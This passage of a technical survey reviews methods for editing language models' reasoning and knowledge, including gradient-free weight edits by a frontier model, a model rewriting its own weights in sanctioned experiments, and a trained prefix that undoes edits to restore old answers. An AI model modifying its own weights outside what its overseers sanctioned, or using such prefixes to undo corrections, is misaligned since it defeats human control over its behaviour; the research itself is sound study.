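*Position* (2025) illustrates how a model can reach valid conclusions without logic. It describes a hypothetical model with just two circuits. One picks out the name that has appeared only once, and the other copies the words that followed that name earlier. Given "If Ann had lunch, then Sam made dinner" and "Ann had lunch", the model outputs "Sam made dinner". It would give the same output if the first sentence used "if and only if" or "and" instead. But given the original first sentence and "Sam made dinner", the circuits would output "Ann had lunch",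 which does not follow.

Changing a premise so that the correct answer changes can expose such shortcuts. *Beyond Surface Forms* (2026) uses such changes to measure how often models stick to the original answer. On logical deduction problems, weaker models showed signs of this, and the tendency decreased with model size. The same test would suit REdit. After an edit that corrects the fallacy about numbers, an experimenter could change "not divisible by 4" to "divisible by 4" and check that the answer becomes "True".

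Lei and colleagues' other benchmarks come closer to testing the rule because their answers vary from question to question. TemplateGSM contains arithmetic problems built from 7,473 templates. In one problem, someone sells 238 air fryers in April and 119 in May, and the model has to give the total. Another problem from the same template has different numbers, so the model can't solve both by memorizing one answer. On 600 such problems, every method did worse than it did on logic, but REdit had the best generality and locality.

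They also tested questions about dates, such as what day follows Christmas Eve in a given year. REdit raised accuracy on the edited pattern from 41.5% to 57.6%, while AlphaEdit reached 50.8%. These gains are harder to explain by the model learning to output a fixed label, but they don't show whether the edit corrected the method of calculation or made the model better at giving answers in the required format.

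In *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) replace 200 rules of mathematics and physics with false ones, such as a geometric mean of √(a + b) instead of √(ab). They then check whether the edited model changes the formula, its description in words and the result for particular numbers. For 16 and 9, the geometric mean should change from 12 to 5.

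Causal tracing linked formulas and descriptions to early layers and numerical cases to middle layers, so the method makes a separate MEMIT edit in each group of layers. On four models with 6 to 8 billion parameters, it beat the strongest alternative by an average of 50 points on consistency across the three forms and 14 points on numerical cases. The edit includes a numerical case, however, so a test must use different numbers to show that the model applies the rule.

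These rules are also easier to edit than modus tollens. The term "geometric mean" appears in questions about it, so an editor can use it as a key for the change, much as ROME attaches a fact to a person's name. In a question about measles and rashes, the model has to recognize modus tollens from the arrangement of "if" and "not", because the rule isn't named.

### Isolating a whole skill

Christ, Gottesman and colleagues (2025), in *Math Neurosurgery*, chose a broader target, the ability to solve mathematics problems. Their method, MathNeuro, needs no gradients. For each weight W, it computes a score over a set of problems:

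S = Σ |W| · ‖X‖

Here ‖X‖ is the overall size of the activations that the weight multiplies on one problem. A weight of 0.5 that multiplies activations of size 4 scores 2, while a weight of 2 that multiplies activations of size 0.5 scores 1. MathNeuro takes the highest-scoring weights for mathematics in each layer and excludes those that also score highly on reading comprehension or general knowledge.

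Christ and colleagues tested five models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Setting the selected weights to zero destroyed the models' ability to solve school mathematics problems, but hurt their other abilities only about as much as zeroing the same number of random weights. Multiplying the selected weights by 1.1, or by 1.01 in the largest model, raised scores by 4% to 17% on the GSM8K problems and by 5% to 35% on the harder MATH problems. These results use whichever proportion of weights worked best for each comparison, so they may somewhat overstate the effects.

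MathNeuro and REdit are both meant to separate one kind of reasoning from everything else a model does, but MathNeuro can only strengthen or weaken that reasoning as a whole. It neither identifies which weights lead to a particular mistake nor supplies a corrected rule.

In *LLM Parameters for Math Across Languages*, Shomali, Victor and colleagues (2026) applied MathNeuro to three models in English, German, French and Hindi and read the solutions to see what the scaling had improved. Most of the gains came from corrected arithmetic, while the logic of the solutions stayed largely the same. In Qwen3-4B, zeroing about one in 100,000 weights that the method had linked to mathematics even raised the English score, mainly because the model formatted its answers better.

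Shomali and colleagues also zeroed random portions of the selected weights. Accuracy fell roughly in proportion to the number zeroed, regardless of which ones. The skill depended on the whole set, so an editor could not correct one kind of step by changing only a small group of weights.

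## Changing how written reasoning unfolds

Lei and colleagues edited models that had to answer straight away. Leading models usually write a chain of thought before answering, so their reasoning path runs through text as well as activations.

Suppose a model has written "Eddie Mathews is a citizen of the United Kingdom. The capital of that country is". The words "United Kingdom" are now part of its input, so it can look up the capital from them. But it can also attend to the activations at "Mathews", which may still lead to the United States. It may also have worked out an answer from the question by the latent two-hop route before it wrote anything. Editing one of these sources may not change the others.

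Written reasoning also lets editors change the course a model's reasoning takes, such as whether it checks a result, starts again, repeats itself or stops. Most weight edits aimed at written reasoning have changed one of these behaviors. These edits often raise test scores, but a higher score doesn't show that the model now draws different conclusions from the same premises.

### Whether the written steps matter

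In *Schrödinger's CoT* (2026), Kang, Musker and colleagues at Brown University tested how much GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, depends on what it has written. They had it add three-digit numbers, a task it might manage with or without written steps. For 111 + 435, it typically writes 111 + 400 = 511, then 511 + 30 = 541, then 541 + 5 = 546.

They wrote 256 chains in this format and changed one digit in a step, for example from 511 + 30 to 611 + 30. A model that computes the next number from the text should then write 641. If it still writes 541, it got the number some other way. On average, the model followed the altered text in 39.3% of cases. Even when it only had to repeat the finished sum, it repeated the altered sum about half the time and otherwise gave the original.

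In a second experiment, Kang and colleagues let the model continue freely after the change and read 60 of the results. In 73% of them, the model pointed out the error and corrected it. In 3%, it carried the error through to a wrong answer. In 13%, it reasoned with the wrong number but still gave the right answer. In 10%, it added a step that made the error look intentional. For example, after an error made it add 500 instead of 100, it subtracted 325 to reach the right sum. In the last two groups, the model was justifying an answer it already had. In the cases where it corrected the error, it may have rechecked the addition or noticed a conflict with an answer it already knew.

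The intervention also changed how the model worked. For the second addition, Kang and colleagues altered the number's activation at one layer at a time. Changes in layers 5 to 19 mostly produced the altered sum, while changes in earlier or later layers mostly left the original sum in place. Late changes probably come after the model has computed its answer, and early ones seem to leave enough layers for it to detect the inconsistency and avoid the number.

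To test this explanation, the researchers recorded the model's attention patterns on 20 unaltered problems and forced them on the altered ones. The model followed the altered number in 73.3% of cases, compared with 21.1% when its attention patterns could change. Forcing patterns from other altered problems gave only 14.7%, so freezing attention alone did not cause the increase.

The model therefore probably relies on this step more in ordinary runs than the first experiment suggested. If an editor makes a model write a new intermediate result, the model may react the same way, attending elsewhere and answering as before. This should happen less on harder problems, where the model would be less able to reach the answer without its written steps. But Kang and colleagues suspect the effect would persist, because each step of a hard problem is still easy.

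### Preventing the model from stopping too early

Sun, Yan and Weng (2025), in *ThinkEdit*, worked with three models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters that had learned to reason from the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. These models sometimes wrote very short chains of thought, and their accuracy was lower when they did, even though one would expect short chains to go with easy problems. The edit has four steps:

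1. Run the model on 1,000 GSM8K problems and collect the chains of thought with more than 1,000 tokens and those with fewer than 100.
2. At each layer, average the residual stream over each group, subtract the short average from the long one, and scale the result to length 1. This gives a direction v that points towards longer reasoning.
3. Measure how strongly each attention head's average output on the short chains points along −v, and select the top 2% of heads.
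4. Remove the part along v from everything these heads write.

If W is a head's output matrix, the new matrix is

W′ = W(I − vvᵀ)

where I is the identity matrix. Let v be (1, 0). A head that used to write (−3, 4), which pushes towards short reasoning, now writes (0, 4). An output of (3, 4) also becomes (0, 4), so the edit removes any push towards longer reasoning that these heads gave on other problems. It changes about 0.1% of the model's parameters.

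The table shows accuracy before and after the edit, averaged over ten runs. MATH-500 is a set of 500 competition-style problems.

| Model | GSM8K | MATH-500 | Shortest 5% of MATH-500 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14B | 90.8% → 93.5% | 91.5% → 91.8% | 86.4% → 89.6% |
| 8B | 82.3% → 89.0% | 87.3% → 87.6% | 82.0% → 92.8% |
| 1.5B | 79.2% → 83.3% | 82.2% → 82.7% | 82.4% → 92.8% |

The gains on GSM8K are clear, but those on MATH-500 are no larger than the variation between runs. The last column overstates the benefit, because the edit also changes which answers are the shortest. In the 8B model, accuracy on the shortest fifth of MATH-500 answers rose by 6.1 points. That gain alone would have raised overall accuracy by 1.2 points, but overall accuracy rose by only 0.3. Either the longer answers got worse, or different problems moved into the shortest fifth.

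Sun and colleagues had also tried adding multiples of v to the activations. Pushing towards shorter reasoning always lowered accuracy. Pushing towards longer reasoning raised the 8B model's GSM8K score by about 10 points but lowered the 1.5B model's by about as much. Longer reasoning helps only if the model uses it well, because the procedure doesn't identify wrong inferences or supply better ones.

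### Replacing a doubt with the next step

Many reasoning models have the opposite habit and keep checking answers that are already right. Vitenko (2026), in *VERS*, tried to reduce this by editing a written explanation of an activation. The method uses a natural language autoencoder, a pair of models trained together, one to turn an activation into text and the other to turn the text back into an activation. In earlier work with such a pair, researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the explanation of a planned rhyme and added the resulting difference to the model's activation.

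VERS makes a more general change. Vitenko took one correct solution by Qwen3-1.7B and found 35 paragraph breaks after which the model wrote an expression of doubt, starting with a word such as "Wait" or "But". The last paragraph of each explanation predicts what the model will write next. Vitenko replaced it with a fixed prediction that the model would continue with something like "Therefore, the total is calculated as follows."

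If R is the model that turns text into an activation, e the original explanation and e′ the edited one, the change at one break is

δ = R(e′) − R(e)

Vitenko scaled the 35 changes to length 1, averaged them and scaled the average to length 1 again. This gives a single direction N. When the model works on a new problem, VERS changes the activation h at each paragraph break after the first 255 tokens of its reasoning:

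h′ = h + α‖h‖N

With α = 1, the added vector is as long as the activation. If h is (3, 4), which has length 5, and N is (1, 0), then h′ is (8, 4). The weights stay the same, so the change must be applied every time the model runs.

On GSM8K, VERS reduced the number of tokens by 45.8% and accuracy by 0.82 points. On MATH-500, it reduced tokens by 31.3% and accuracy by 3.05 points. The direction also worked in larger models, with up to 235 billion parameters, after Vitenko translated it with a fitted linear map and tuned its strength. On competition problems, accuracy fell by 3 to 7 points at every size.

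The losses show that VERS suppresses useful checks along with useless ones. One of the 35 doubts came after the model had calculated an area of 624 for a figure whose area the problem gave as 288, and the doubt was justified. In a separate sample, the model already had the right answer before 42.6% of its doubting paragraphs, and the check left that answer unchanged in 97% of those cases. A classifier could predict fairly well whether a useful check was about to begin, but neither of the two selective versions Vitenko tried improved the balance between accuracy and length.

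It is also unclear how much the explanations contribute. The autoencoder captured only 30% of the variation in activations from reasoning text, compared with 63% for web pages and chats. Vitenko also did not test whether generic sentences would have worked as well. The edit names a next step, but the experiments show only that the model expresses less self-doubt. To change an inference this way, an editor would have to alter the part of the explanation that describes an intermediate result, as in the rhyme experiment, and check that later steps used the new result.

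### A frontier model as the editor

ThinkEdit and VERS both start from a researcher's idea of what to change. In weight-space programming, a frontier language model instead diagnoses what is wrong with another network and rewrites its weights, without gradients or a training procedure. *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (Takehi, Teoh and colleagues, November 2, 2026) introduced the term and used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as the editor. In some experiments, GPT-6 Astra read the raw weights of small networks and described what each had learned to do, or wrote the weights of small game-playing networks from scratch.

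For the experiment on reasoning, Takehi and colleagues asked Astra to make Qwen3.5-0.8B, a model with 0.8 billion parameters, better at mathematics. Astra had practice questions, a Python session with the weights loaded, and 50 requests to run the model, each of which could cover hundreds of examples. Franzen (2026), in *'Like gene editing for neural networks'*, gives the results from the team's documentation:

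| Measure | Original | Edited |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 7.9% | 48.1% |
| GSM8K | 13.8% | 67.1% |
| IFEval, a test of following instructions | 21.0% | 62.3% |
| MATH-500 answers that reached the token limit | 93.0% | 33.1% |

The edit changed about 0.016% of the weights. Finding it took 158 conversational turns and 20.3 hours, including 4.7 hours of waiting for a service to come back.

The result in the last row explains most of the others. The small model often falls into loops, repeating the same few lines until it reaches the limit of 32,768 tokens. After the edit, an additional 60% of all answers finished within the limit, which is more than enough to account for a gain of 40 points. Takehi and colleagues also attribute the gain to the removal of loops. Astra could not meaningfully improve the mathematics of Gemma 3 270M, a different small model, which rarely loops.

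Some early commentary treated the result as evidence that a language model can understand weights by looking at them. The blogger honnibal (2026), in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post is misleading*, objected that the experiments on raw weights and the repair of Qwen used different techniques. For the repair, Astra wrote Python programs and tested their effects. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) adds that an edit can improve a benchmark score because the editor searched well rather than because it understood the network. When a model in that study had to read weights without running code, its performance was best described as "local arithmetic plus priors".

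### How the edit breaks a loop

Takehi and colleagues released the search logs, and Barry (2026) used them in *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?* to explain the edit. Astra wrote four pairs of short texts, each containing a productive piece of reasoning and a repetitive version of it. It ran them through Qwen, averaged the residual stream over each kind of text and took the difference. Scaling the difference to length 1 gave a direction u in which the activations move when the model loops.

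Astra then changed some of the columns w of the MLPs' second matrices in layers 15 and 19:

w′ = w − α(u·w)u

With α = 1, this removes the part of the column that points along u, as ThinkEdit does for attention heads. Astra chose α = 6, which reverses that part and makes it five times as strong, so a column that pushed the model towards a loop now pushes it away. For example, if u is (1, 0), the column (0.5, 1) becomes (−2.5, 1).

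Astra settled on these numbers by trial and error. On practice problems, Qwen scored about 9% before the edit, 33% with α = 1 on every column in the two layers, and 55% with α = 6 on 64 columns in each layer. With a random direction in place of u, it scored only 12.5%, so the choice of u mattered.

The change to each matrix has rank one, like a ROME edit, but it isn't tied to a particular subject. The edited columns respond to whatever usually activates them, and the edit always writes a multiple of the same vector u. *A closer look at "Sparks of Weight-Space Programming"* (ZhiW, 2026), a post by four researchers at UC San Diego, therefore describes the edit as activation steering, a known technique, with a strength that depends on the input. The post also notes that Astra's instructions mentioned looping as a possible problem but did not say how to fix it.

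Barry showed that ordinary optimization could replace most of the search. Let vⱼ be the amount of u to add to column j, and h the vector of activations that multiply the columns at one token. The edit then pushes that token's residual stream by v·h along u. Barry looked for the v that minimizes

Σ |vⱼ|, subject to v·h ≤ −δ at looping tokens and |v·h| ≤ ε at productive ones

The first condition requires a push of at least δ away from the loop, and the second allows hardly any push when the model is reasoning normally. No v met every condition, so Barry penalized violations instead. Each solution took about a minute and changed about 16,000 weights instead of 130,000. Barry's edit scored 51.7% on MATH-500 with Astra's u, compared with 50.9% for Astra's edit in the same tests. It scored 47.8% with a direction calculated from Qwen's own loops by a simple repetition detector. Both versions reused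 the layers Astra had chosen, so they don't replace the whole investigation.

### A constant push towards finishing

In *A Bias in Disguise*, Syed (2026) asked how a repair by ordinary training would compare, and whether it matters which weights are edited. Syed had Qwen3.5-0.8B solve training problems with its thinking mode off, so that it gave worked answers without first writing a long chain of thought. Syed then trained a small number of weights on the model's correct answers, rewritten as finished chains of thought.

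With a limit of 4,096 tokens, the unedited model scored 15.4% on MATH-500 in thinking mode, and at most two of its 500 answers finished their reasoning. Training the 1,398 weights with the largest gradients raised the score to 42.9%, and training only 140 raised it to 39.0%. Training 1,398 weights at random positions gave only 16.3%, but training 139,750 at random positions, slightly more than Astra changed, gave 43.4%. An edit of that size can therefore stop the loops without careful placement, as long as its values are trained.

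Much of the 1,398-weight edit has the effect of adding a nearly constant vector to the residual stream. Nearly two-thirds of the weights were in four columns, each multiplied by an activation that hardly varies from token to token. One of these activations has an average of −2.69 and a standard deviation of 0.07, so changing its column by (0.1, 0) adds roughly (−0.27, 0) to the residual stream at every token. Many networks have separate parameters, called biases, for adding such a constant. Qwen's linear layers have none, so training approximated a bias by changing these columns.

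Syed checked this by training only the four columns and then replacing the edit with three fixed vectors, one for each affected layer. On 96 problems, the unedited model scored 11.5% alone and 45.8% with the vectors added, while the edited model scored 42.7%. The vectors matched the edit's accuracy but led to somewhat fewer finished answers. They can't contain a new rule of inference, because they are the same for every problem and step.

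With thinking mode off, the unedited model already scored 41.0%, about the same as the small edits achieved with thinking mode on. Syed concludes that the edits make thinking mode usable but add little ability to reason. However, they change the text leading up to the end of the reasoning, not just the probability of stopping. Given the edited model's text up to the point where it finished reasoning, the unedited model would also have finished there in 94% of cases. The unedited model could therefore stop at the end of a solution, but it rarely got that far.

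The effect of Astra's edit varies as the model reasons. The 64 columns in each layer wrote 40% to 56% more along u when the model was looping than when it was on its way to finishing. The edit also allows longer reasoning than the 1,398-weight edit. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, it scored 6.7% in Syed's version of the original test, compared with 39.5% for the smaller edit. With 32,768 tokens, it scored 52.1%, compared with 45.7%. Combining Astra's edit with a half-strength version of Syed's largest edit gave 62.2%.

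Syed suggests that Astra's edit may improve how the model reasons, while the constant push helps it stop once it is done. The scores are consistent with that, but a model that could already solve a problem, given enough time, would also score higher once it stopped repeating itself. With Astra's edit, 77% of the finished answers were correct, but those were probably for the easier problems.

### Repeated searches and a larger model

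A single successful search is also weak evidence of how often the approach works. *Exploring Weight-Space Programming* (Hu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports 16 searches with Astra on seven benchmarks, using Qwen3.5-0.8B and the 9-billion-parameter version. Each search had 50 requests to run the model and could end by keeping the original weights.

Their best mathematics edit changed only 1,023 parameters, in one column of an MLP matrix in layer 23, and raised the small model's MATH-500 score by 29.45 points, from 8.35% to 37.80%. Two further searches with the same goal produced edits to the same matrix. One edit changed about a million values and gained 5.00 points, while the other changed almost two million and gained 27.30. Neither the number of edited weights nor the choice of matrix determined the result.

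The mathematics edit also raised the small model's score on SciBench, a set of scientific problems, by 20.10 points. An edit found by searching on SciBench itself raised it by 17.11. This is easy to explain if both edits removed the same loops, but would be surprising if each had improved a particular kind of inference. The mathematics edit did not help with scientific programming.

Six of the 16 searches kept the original weights, four of them on the 9B model, where gains were small. The edits Astra kept for that model added 1.85 points on IFEval, 3.03 on SciBench and 1.54 on scientific programming. The last gain, from 1.54% to 3.08%, was probably a single extra problem. On MATH-500, the 9B model started at 97.70%, and the best candidate lowered this slightly. Hu and colleagues point out that a stronger model has less room to improve. It also seems to have fewer obvious faults to repair.

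*Keel* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2026) gives a statistical reason why these searches find loops. In that work, Astra repaired two small models that answer questions about images. A test of a few hundred questions measures accuracy with a standard error of a few points, about as large as the gain from a useful edit. With 512 questions and 50% accuracy, for example, the standard error is 2.2 points. But when a repair works, the share of answers that end in a loop changes by many times its standard error. Editors given no diagnosis and told only to raise accuracy mostly made no edit.

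A faulty inference that affects one answer in fifty would be even harder to detect in this way. An editor would need a test designed for that inference, such as the questions Lei and colleagues used for REdit.

*Keel* also compares its weight edit with budget forcing, a rule that needs no edit. Budget forcing ends the reasoning as it approaches the token limit and prompts the model to answer. In the 2-billion-parameter model, this raised average accuracy on six image benchmarks from 65.2% to 71.3%, and adding the weight edit brought it to 72.3%. Most of the gain therefore came from making the model answer in time.

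*WeightBench* (2026) limits computing power and the size of edits to prevent trial and error. It found that language models could write small control networks from a description but still lacked the precision to repair a large language model without causing serious damage elsewhere.

### A model that edits its own weights

In all these experiments, a much stronger model did the editing. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2026), from the same group as *Keel*, Qwen3.5-27B edited itself. It had access to its own weights and its graded answers to practice problems. It could run Python code, read its activations and compare itself with and without an edit, but it could not use gradients. In the main experiment, the software tested each proposed edit once on reserved problems, and the model then submitted or withdrew the edit.

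It withdrew in five of the first eight sessions. Two of the three submitted edits were significantly better than the original model on 490 new problems, and the best raised accuracy by 6.6 points, from about 57% to 64%. Every session started from the original weights, so later edits did not build on earlier ones.

The main failure was again that the model didn't finish its answers. In one example, the original model repeated one sentence 549 times and never answered, while the edited model solved the problem. The instructions were to find an edit that would reduce the number of answers lost to the main failure without lowering accuracy. They included a function for weakening a matrix's output along a chosen direction, the same kind of change that Astra had made to the smaller model.

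Smaller versions of Qwen did not manage this. The 2B model made no edit, the 4B model withdrew edits that had stopped it from solving anything, and the 9B model submitted one that lowered its accuracy from 47.5% to zero. Fan and colleagues conclude that the ability emerges with scale, but this is weak evidence because each smaller model had only one session, and the 27B model also failed in its first.

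In a second task, the experimenters overwrote eight rows of an MLP matrix in a copy of the model with noise about 200 times as large as the normal weights. The intact model found the damaged matrix and rewrote the rows without seeing the originals. The copy's accuracy on mathematics rose from zero to 33%, and it regained 83% of the original accuracy on image questions. The repair restored computations that the noise had disrupted, but the model did not have to identify a wrong step of reasoning. Weights that large are also easy to spot, whereas nobody knows what an unsound inference would look like in a weight matrix.

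### Writing a task into the weights

One application of weight-space programming does change what a model computes. A language model can often perform a task after seeing a few solved examples in the prompt, which is called in-context learning. In *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, Skianis and Likas (2026) asked four frontier models to edit weaker models to perform six such tasks without examples.

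In most runs, the editors measured how the examples shifted the residual stream at the last token of the prompt and wrote that shift into the weights, although nobody had told them about in-context learning. The smallest edits made otherwise almost inactive MLP neurons respond to the format of the prompt. The edited models were about as accurate as both the original models with examples in the prompt and models fine-tuned on the same examples.

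Like relation patching in Yao and colleagues' experiments, this edit changes the operation that the model applies to its input, but the change is permanent. The model could already perform the operation when the prompt included the examples, and the edit made it select that operation without them. Correcting a fallacy would instead mean supplying an inference that the model gets wrong. The edited models also did worse when the prompt's wording changed, because the new weights responded to a particular format, just as a ROME edit responds to a particular name.

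## Checking that the computation changed and not only the answer

An edited model that names London as the capital of Mathews's country may have first identified the country as the United Kingdom. It may instead have learned a direct link from Mathews to London, which would not help it name the country's head of state. An editor has to test more than the capital to tell which of these happened.

### A procedure for accepting or rejecting an edit

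The editor should save the original weights and set pass marks before making the edit. Each of the first six steps catches a different failure:

1. Ask held-out chains that played no part in tracing, training or tuning, such as one about the official language of Mathews's country. This catches an edit that works only for the question it was built on.
2. Ask questions whose answers must stay fixed, and compare each answer with the one from before the edit. This catches a change to Hank Aaron's citizenship or to the capital of the United States.
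3. Repeat the edited question after some text that mentions the old answer. This catches an old fact that the edit has only covered up.
4. Patch the intermediate result in both directions. The edited model's bridge activation should make the original model answer "London", and the original activation should make the edited model answer "Washington, D.C." This catches an answer that changed without the bridge.
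5. Make a random edit of the same size, with the same types of matrices and the same training. This catches a gain that almost any change would have produced.
6. Run general benchmarks. These catch damage to abilities that the fixed cases don't cover.
7. Restore the saved weights if the edit misses a pass mark.

In the first two steps, the model should generate its answers freely. Some tests instead use teacher forcing, which feeds the model the correct earlier tokens in place of its own. A model that would have started its answer with "America" is then given "United" and only has to add "Kingdom". *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) reports that every method scored lower with free generation, and that the weaker methods lost the most.

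The fixed cases should include negated prompts. After an edit that changes a person's mother tongue to English, the model should not complete "The mother tongue of this person is not" with "English". *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) uses such prompts and concludes that most of editing's apparent success comes from shortcuts.

Shi's test of restoring the old entity covers one direction of step 4. Kang and colleagues found with altered sums that a patch can also switch the model to a different mechanism, so a failed patch doesn't prove that the bridge is unused. For step 5, MCircKE's random-edge control was a weak comparison because it didn't match the number of trainable weights.

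For step 6, *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors* (2025) recommends LAMBADA, in which the model predicts the last word of a passage, and HellaSwag, in which it chooses the most plausible continuation. Both test ordinary language use, which factual questions may not test.

An edit is easiest to remove when it is stored separately from the main weights. *REPAIR* (2025) stores edits in a side memory, monitors their errors on new examples, and removes any edit whose error rate passes a threshold. An editor can also subtract the latest change to the main weights, but removing an older change may disturb later edits that were calculated with it in place.

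### How large a lead has to be

Suppose an edited model answers 124 of 200 held-out questions correctly, or 62%. The 95% interval extends on each side by about

1.96 × √(0.62 × 0.38 / 200) = 0.067

The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 69%. Halving that range takes four times as many questions, and narrowing it to 2 points either way takes about 2,300 questions.

If a second method scores 57% on the same questions, 5 points below the first, the gap may be noise. The margin of error depends on how often the two methods disagree. If only the first is right on 20 questions and only the second on 10, the interval for the difference is 5 points plus or minus 5.3, which includes zero. If the split is 12 to 2, the difference is still 5 points, but the margin is only 3.6, so the interval excludes zero.

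LEGIBLE scored 62% on 213 questions with Llama-3-8B. Its 11-point lead over the unedited model is larger than the margin of error, which would be about 9 points if the two scores came from separate sets of questions. The differences of 1 to 4 points between CaKE and fine-tuning are smaller than that margin. The margin also leaves out variation between training runs, which can add uncertainty.

### Old answers that return

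*Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing* (Xie, Cao and colleagues, 2025) calls an edit superficial if the model gives the new answer to ordinary prompts but returns to the old one when certain text precedes the prompt. In the paper's example, a model edited to change the American president from Joe Biden to Donald Trump completes "The President of the United States is" with "Donald Trump". But if the question "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?" comes first, it answers "Joe Biden".

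They tested seven editing methods on three models, using facts from CounterFact and ZsRE that the models had known before the edit. Before each prompt they put a Wikipedia summary of the old answer, the old answer repeated, or a question like the one about Biden. The table shows how often Llama-3-8B returned to the old answer on the CounterFact cases:

| Method | New answer without added text | Old answer after summary | Old answer after repetition | Old answer after question |
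|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 100% | 49% | 31% | 29% |
| ROME | 100% | 55% | 62% | 38% |
| MEMIT | 100% | 53% | 40% | 37% |
| AlphaEdit | 100% | 73% | 68% | 35% |

Of these four methods, AlphaEdit preserved other facts best, but it also returned to the old answer most often after a summary or repetition.

The rates don't describe edits in general, because Xie and colleagues built the test sets from cases that met their definition of superficial editing. Repeating a name also makes a model more likely to output it, even without an edit. A useful control would be to put text about a wrong answer before a prompt about an unedited fact and count how often the model gives that answer.

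To find the internal causes, Xie and colleagues ran edited models with and without the added text, then copied activations from the run with the text into the run without it. At the last token of the subject, the copied activations made the new answer less likely, mainly in the early layers. The logit lens showed that the added text kept the new answer from building up there, although the old answer still ranked below it. At the last token of the prompt, the effect came in later layers, where certain attention heads brought in the old answer and it overtook the new one.

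Xie and colleagues then switched off the heads whose outputs most favoured the old answer. In the Llama model edited with ROME, the old answer's average probability fell from 57% to 36%, and the new answer's rose from 16% to 21%. The old answer remained more likely in all six combinations of model and method, so these heads explain only part of its return. Removing selected directions from the heads' output matrices had a similar but smaller effect.

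*One Mask to Rule Them All* suggests why the old answer remains in the model and can return after an edit. ROME and MEMIT make the edited layer write an unusually strong signal, and later attention heads concentrate on it at the expense of the original fact. GPT-2 XL gave its original answers an average probability of 4.5%, but gave ROME's new answers 87%. Such high confidence in a new fact may therefore be a sign that the edit has overridden the original fact without removing it.

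An old answer can also return without being mentioned. Baser, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *The Truth Beneath the Tokens*, trained a prefix of 16 vectors on 1,000 edited facts and put it before prompts that tested 1,000 other edited facts. Across three models and five editing methods, it restored the original model's top prediction for 80% of the facts not used in training. A prefix made of ordinary text tokens restored 49%. The same prefix was used for every fact, so it could not have contained the individual answers. Finding the prefix required the old answers to the training facts, but anyone who could type a prompt could then use the text version.

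### When other components take over

An old answer can also survive through self-repair. When researchers disable one component, others often make up for part of the loss. In an early example, GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and three attention heads copy "Mary" to the output. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu et al., 2026) reports that disabling all three reduces the model's preference for "Mary" over "John" by only 0.28 logits out of 2.57, because eight backup heads compensate.

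In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found something similar in factual recall. When they disabled one attention layer, another compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and might otherwise have explained the compensation.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured self-repair for single heads on ordinary text. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the right token's logit, but disabling it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the rest of the model has compensated for the other 0.3. The amount of repair varied greatly between tokens, and repair was usually incomplete.

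Some self-repair happens without a backup component taking over. Before the output, the model rescales the residual stream according to its length. Disabling a head usually shortens the stream, so the rescaling amplifies what is left. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect. In other cases, a later neuron normally cancels part of the head's output. If a head adds 1 to a logit and a neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, removing the head also removes the subtraction, and the logit falls by only 0.3. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of the repair in the "Mary" circuit to two heads that normally suppress the predicted name.

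Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that even apparent backups are doing what they always do. They varied the strength λ of a signal in models that judged statements true or false, from 1 (normal) through 0 (removed) to −1 (reversed). A later component's contribution to the original verdict was close to a straight line:

E(λ) = own + γλ

With own = 0.4 and a slope of γ = −0.5, the component contributes −0.1 normally and 0.4 when the signal is gone. Its contribution follows the same linear function of the signal in both cases, even though it seems to switch on when the signal is removed. Of 81 components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. How closely the components' weights aligned partly predicted the size of the slope, so an editor could look for likely compensators before making an edit.

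In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that layers in undisturbed models partly reverse what the previous layer has just written, in five of seven model families. The next layer also adjusts its correction to the strength of what it receives, so it may weaken an edit written into a single layer. GPT-2, on which researchers developed many editing methods, is one of the two exceptions.

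Larger models may repair less of the damage when attention heads are disabled. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) disabled enough heads to remove 0.5 logits of direct support for the right name. A model with 410 million parameters recovered all of it, while 0.38 of the loss remained in a model with 12 billion. They found this trend on a single sentence task, and frontier models are much larger than any they tested.

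### What self-repair hides from a trace

If either of two heads can carry "United States" to the last token, a tracer that disables them one at a time may discard both, because each head's effect shows only when the other is disabled.

Gong and colleagues use this to find backup heads. They measure the effect of disabling each head twice, once in the intact model and once with the known heads already disabled, and rank the heads by how much the effect increases. On the "Mary" circuit, this ranked a true backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 58% for EAP-IG on the intact model and 50% for guessing. When they instead disabled other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the figure was about 40%, so the method depends on knowing the main heads first.

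If an editor stops one head from carrying "United States" but misses a second head that acts as a backup, the model might still answer "Washington, D.C." Training on the new answer gives some protection against this, because the loss includes whatever the backup head adds on the training prompts. The backup may still affect answers to other questions. Edits that remove a direction from selected heads without further training, as ThinkEdit does, don't have this protection.

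This is a prediction, since these experiments disabled components and did not insert new facts. But repair does occur after changes to the weights. When Gupta and colleagues coarsely rounded the weights of ten heads in the smallest model, the heads' direct contribution fell by 1.70 logits, but the output fell by only 0.54.

Not every computation has a strong backup. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) removed the first circuit and searched for a second, but found almost nothing in four models. The first circuit may have included early steps that any backup would also need. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that two circuits with few shared edges can both explain a task if their contributions to the answer match closely, but the proof doesn't show how often that happens.

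### Thousands of edits

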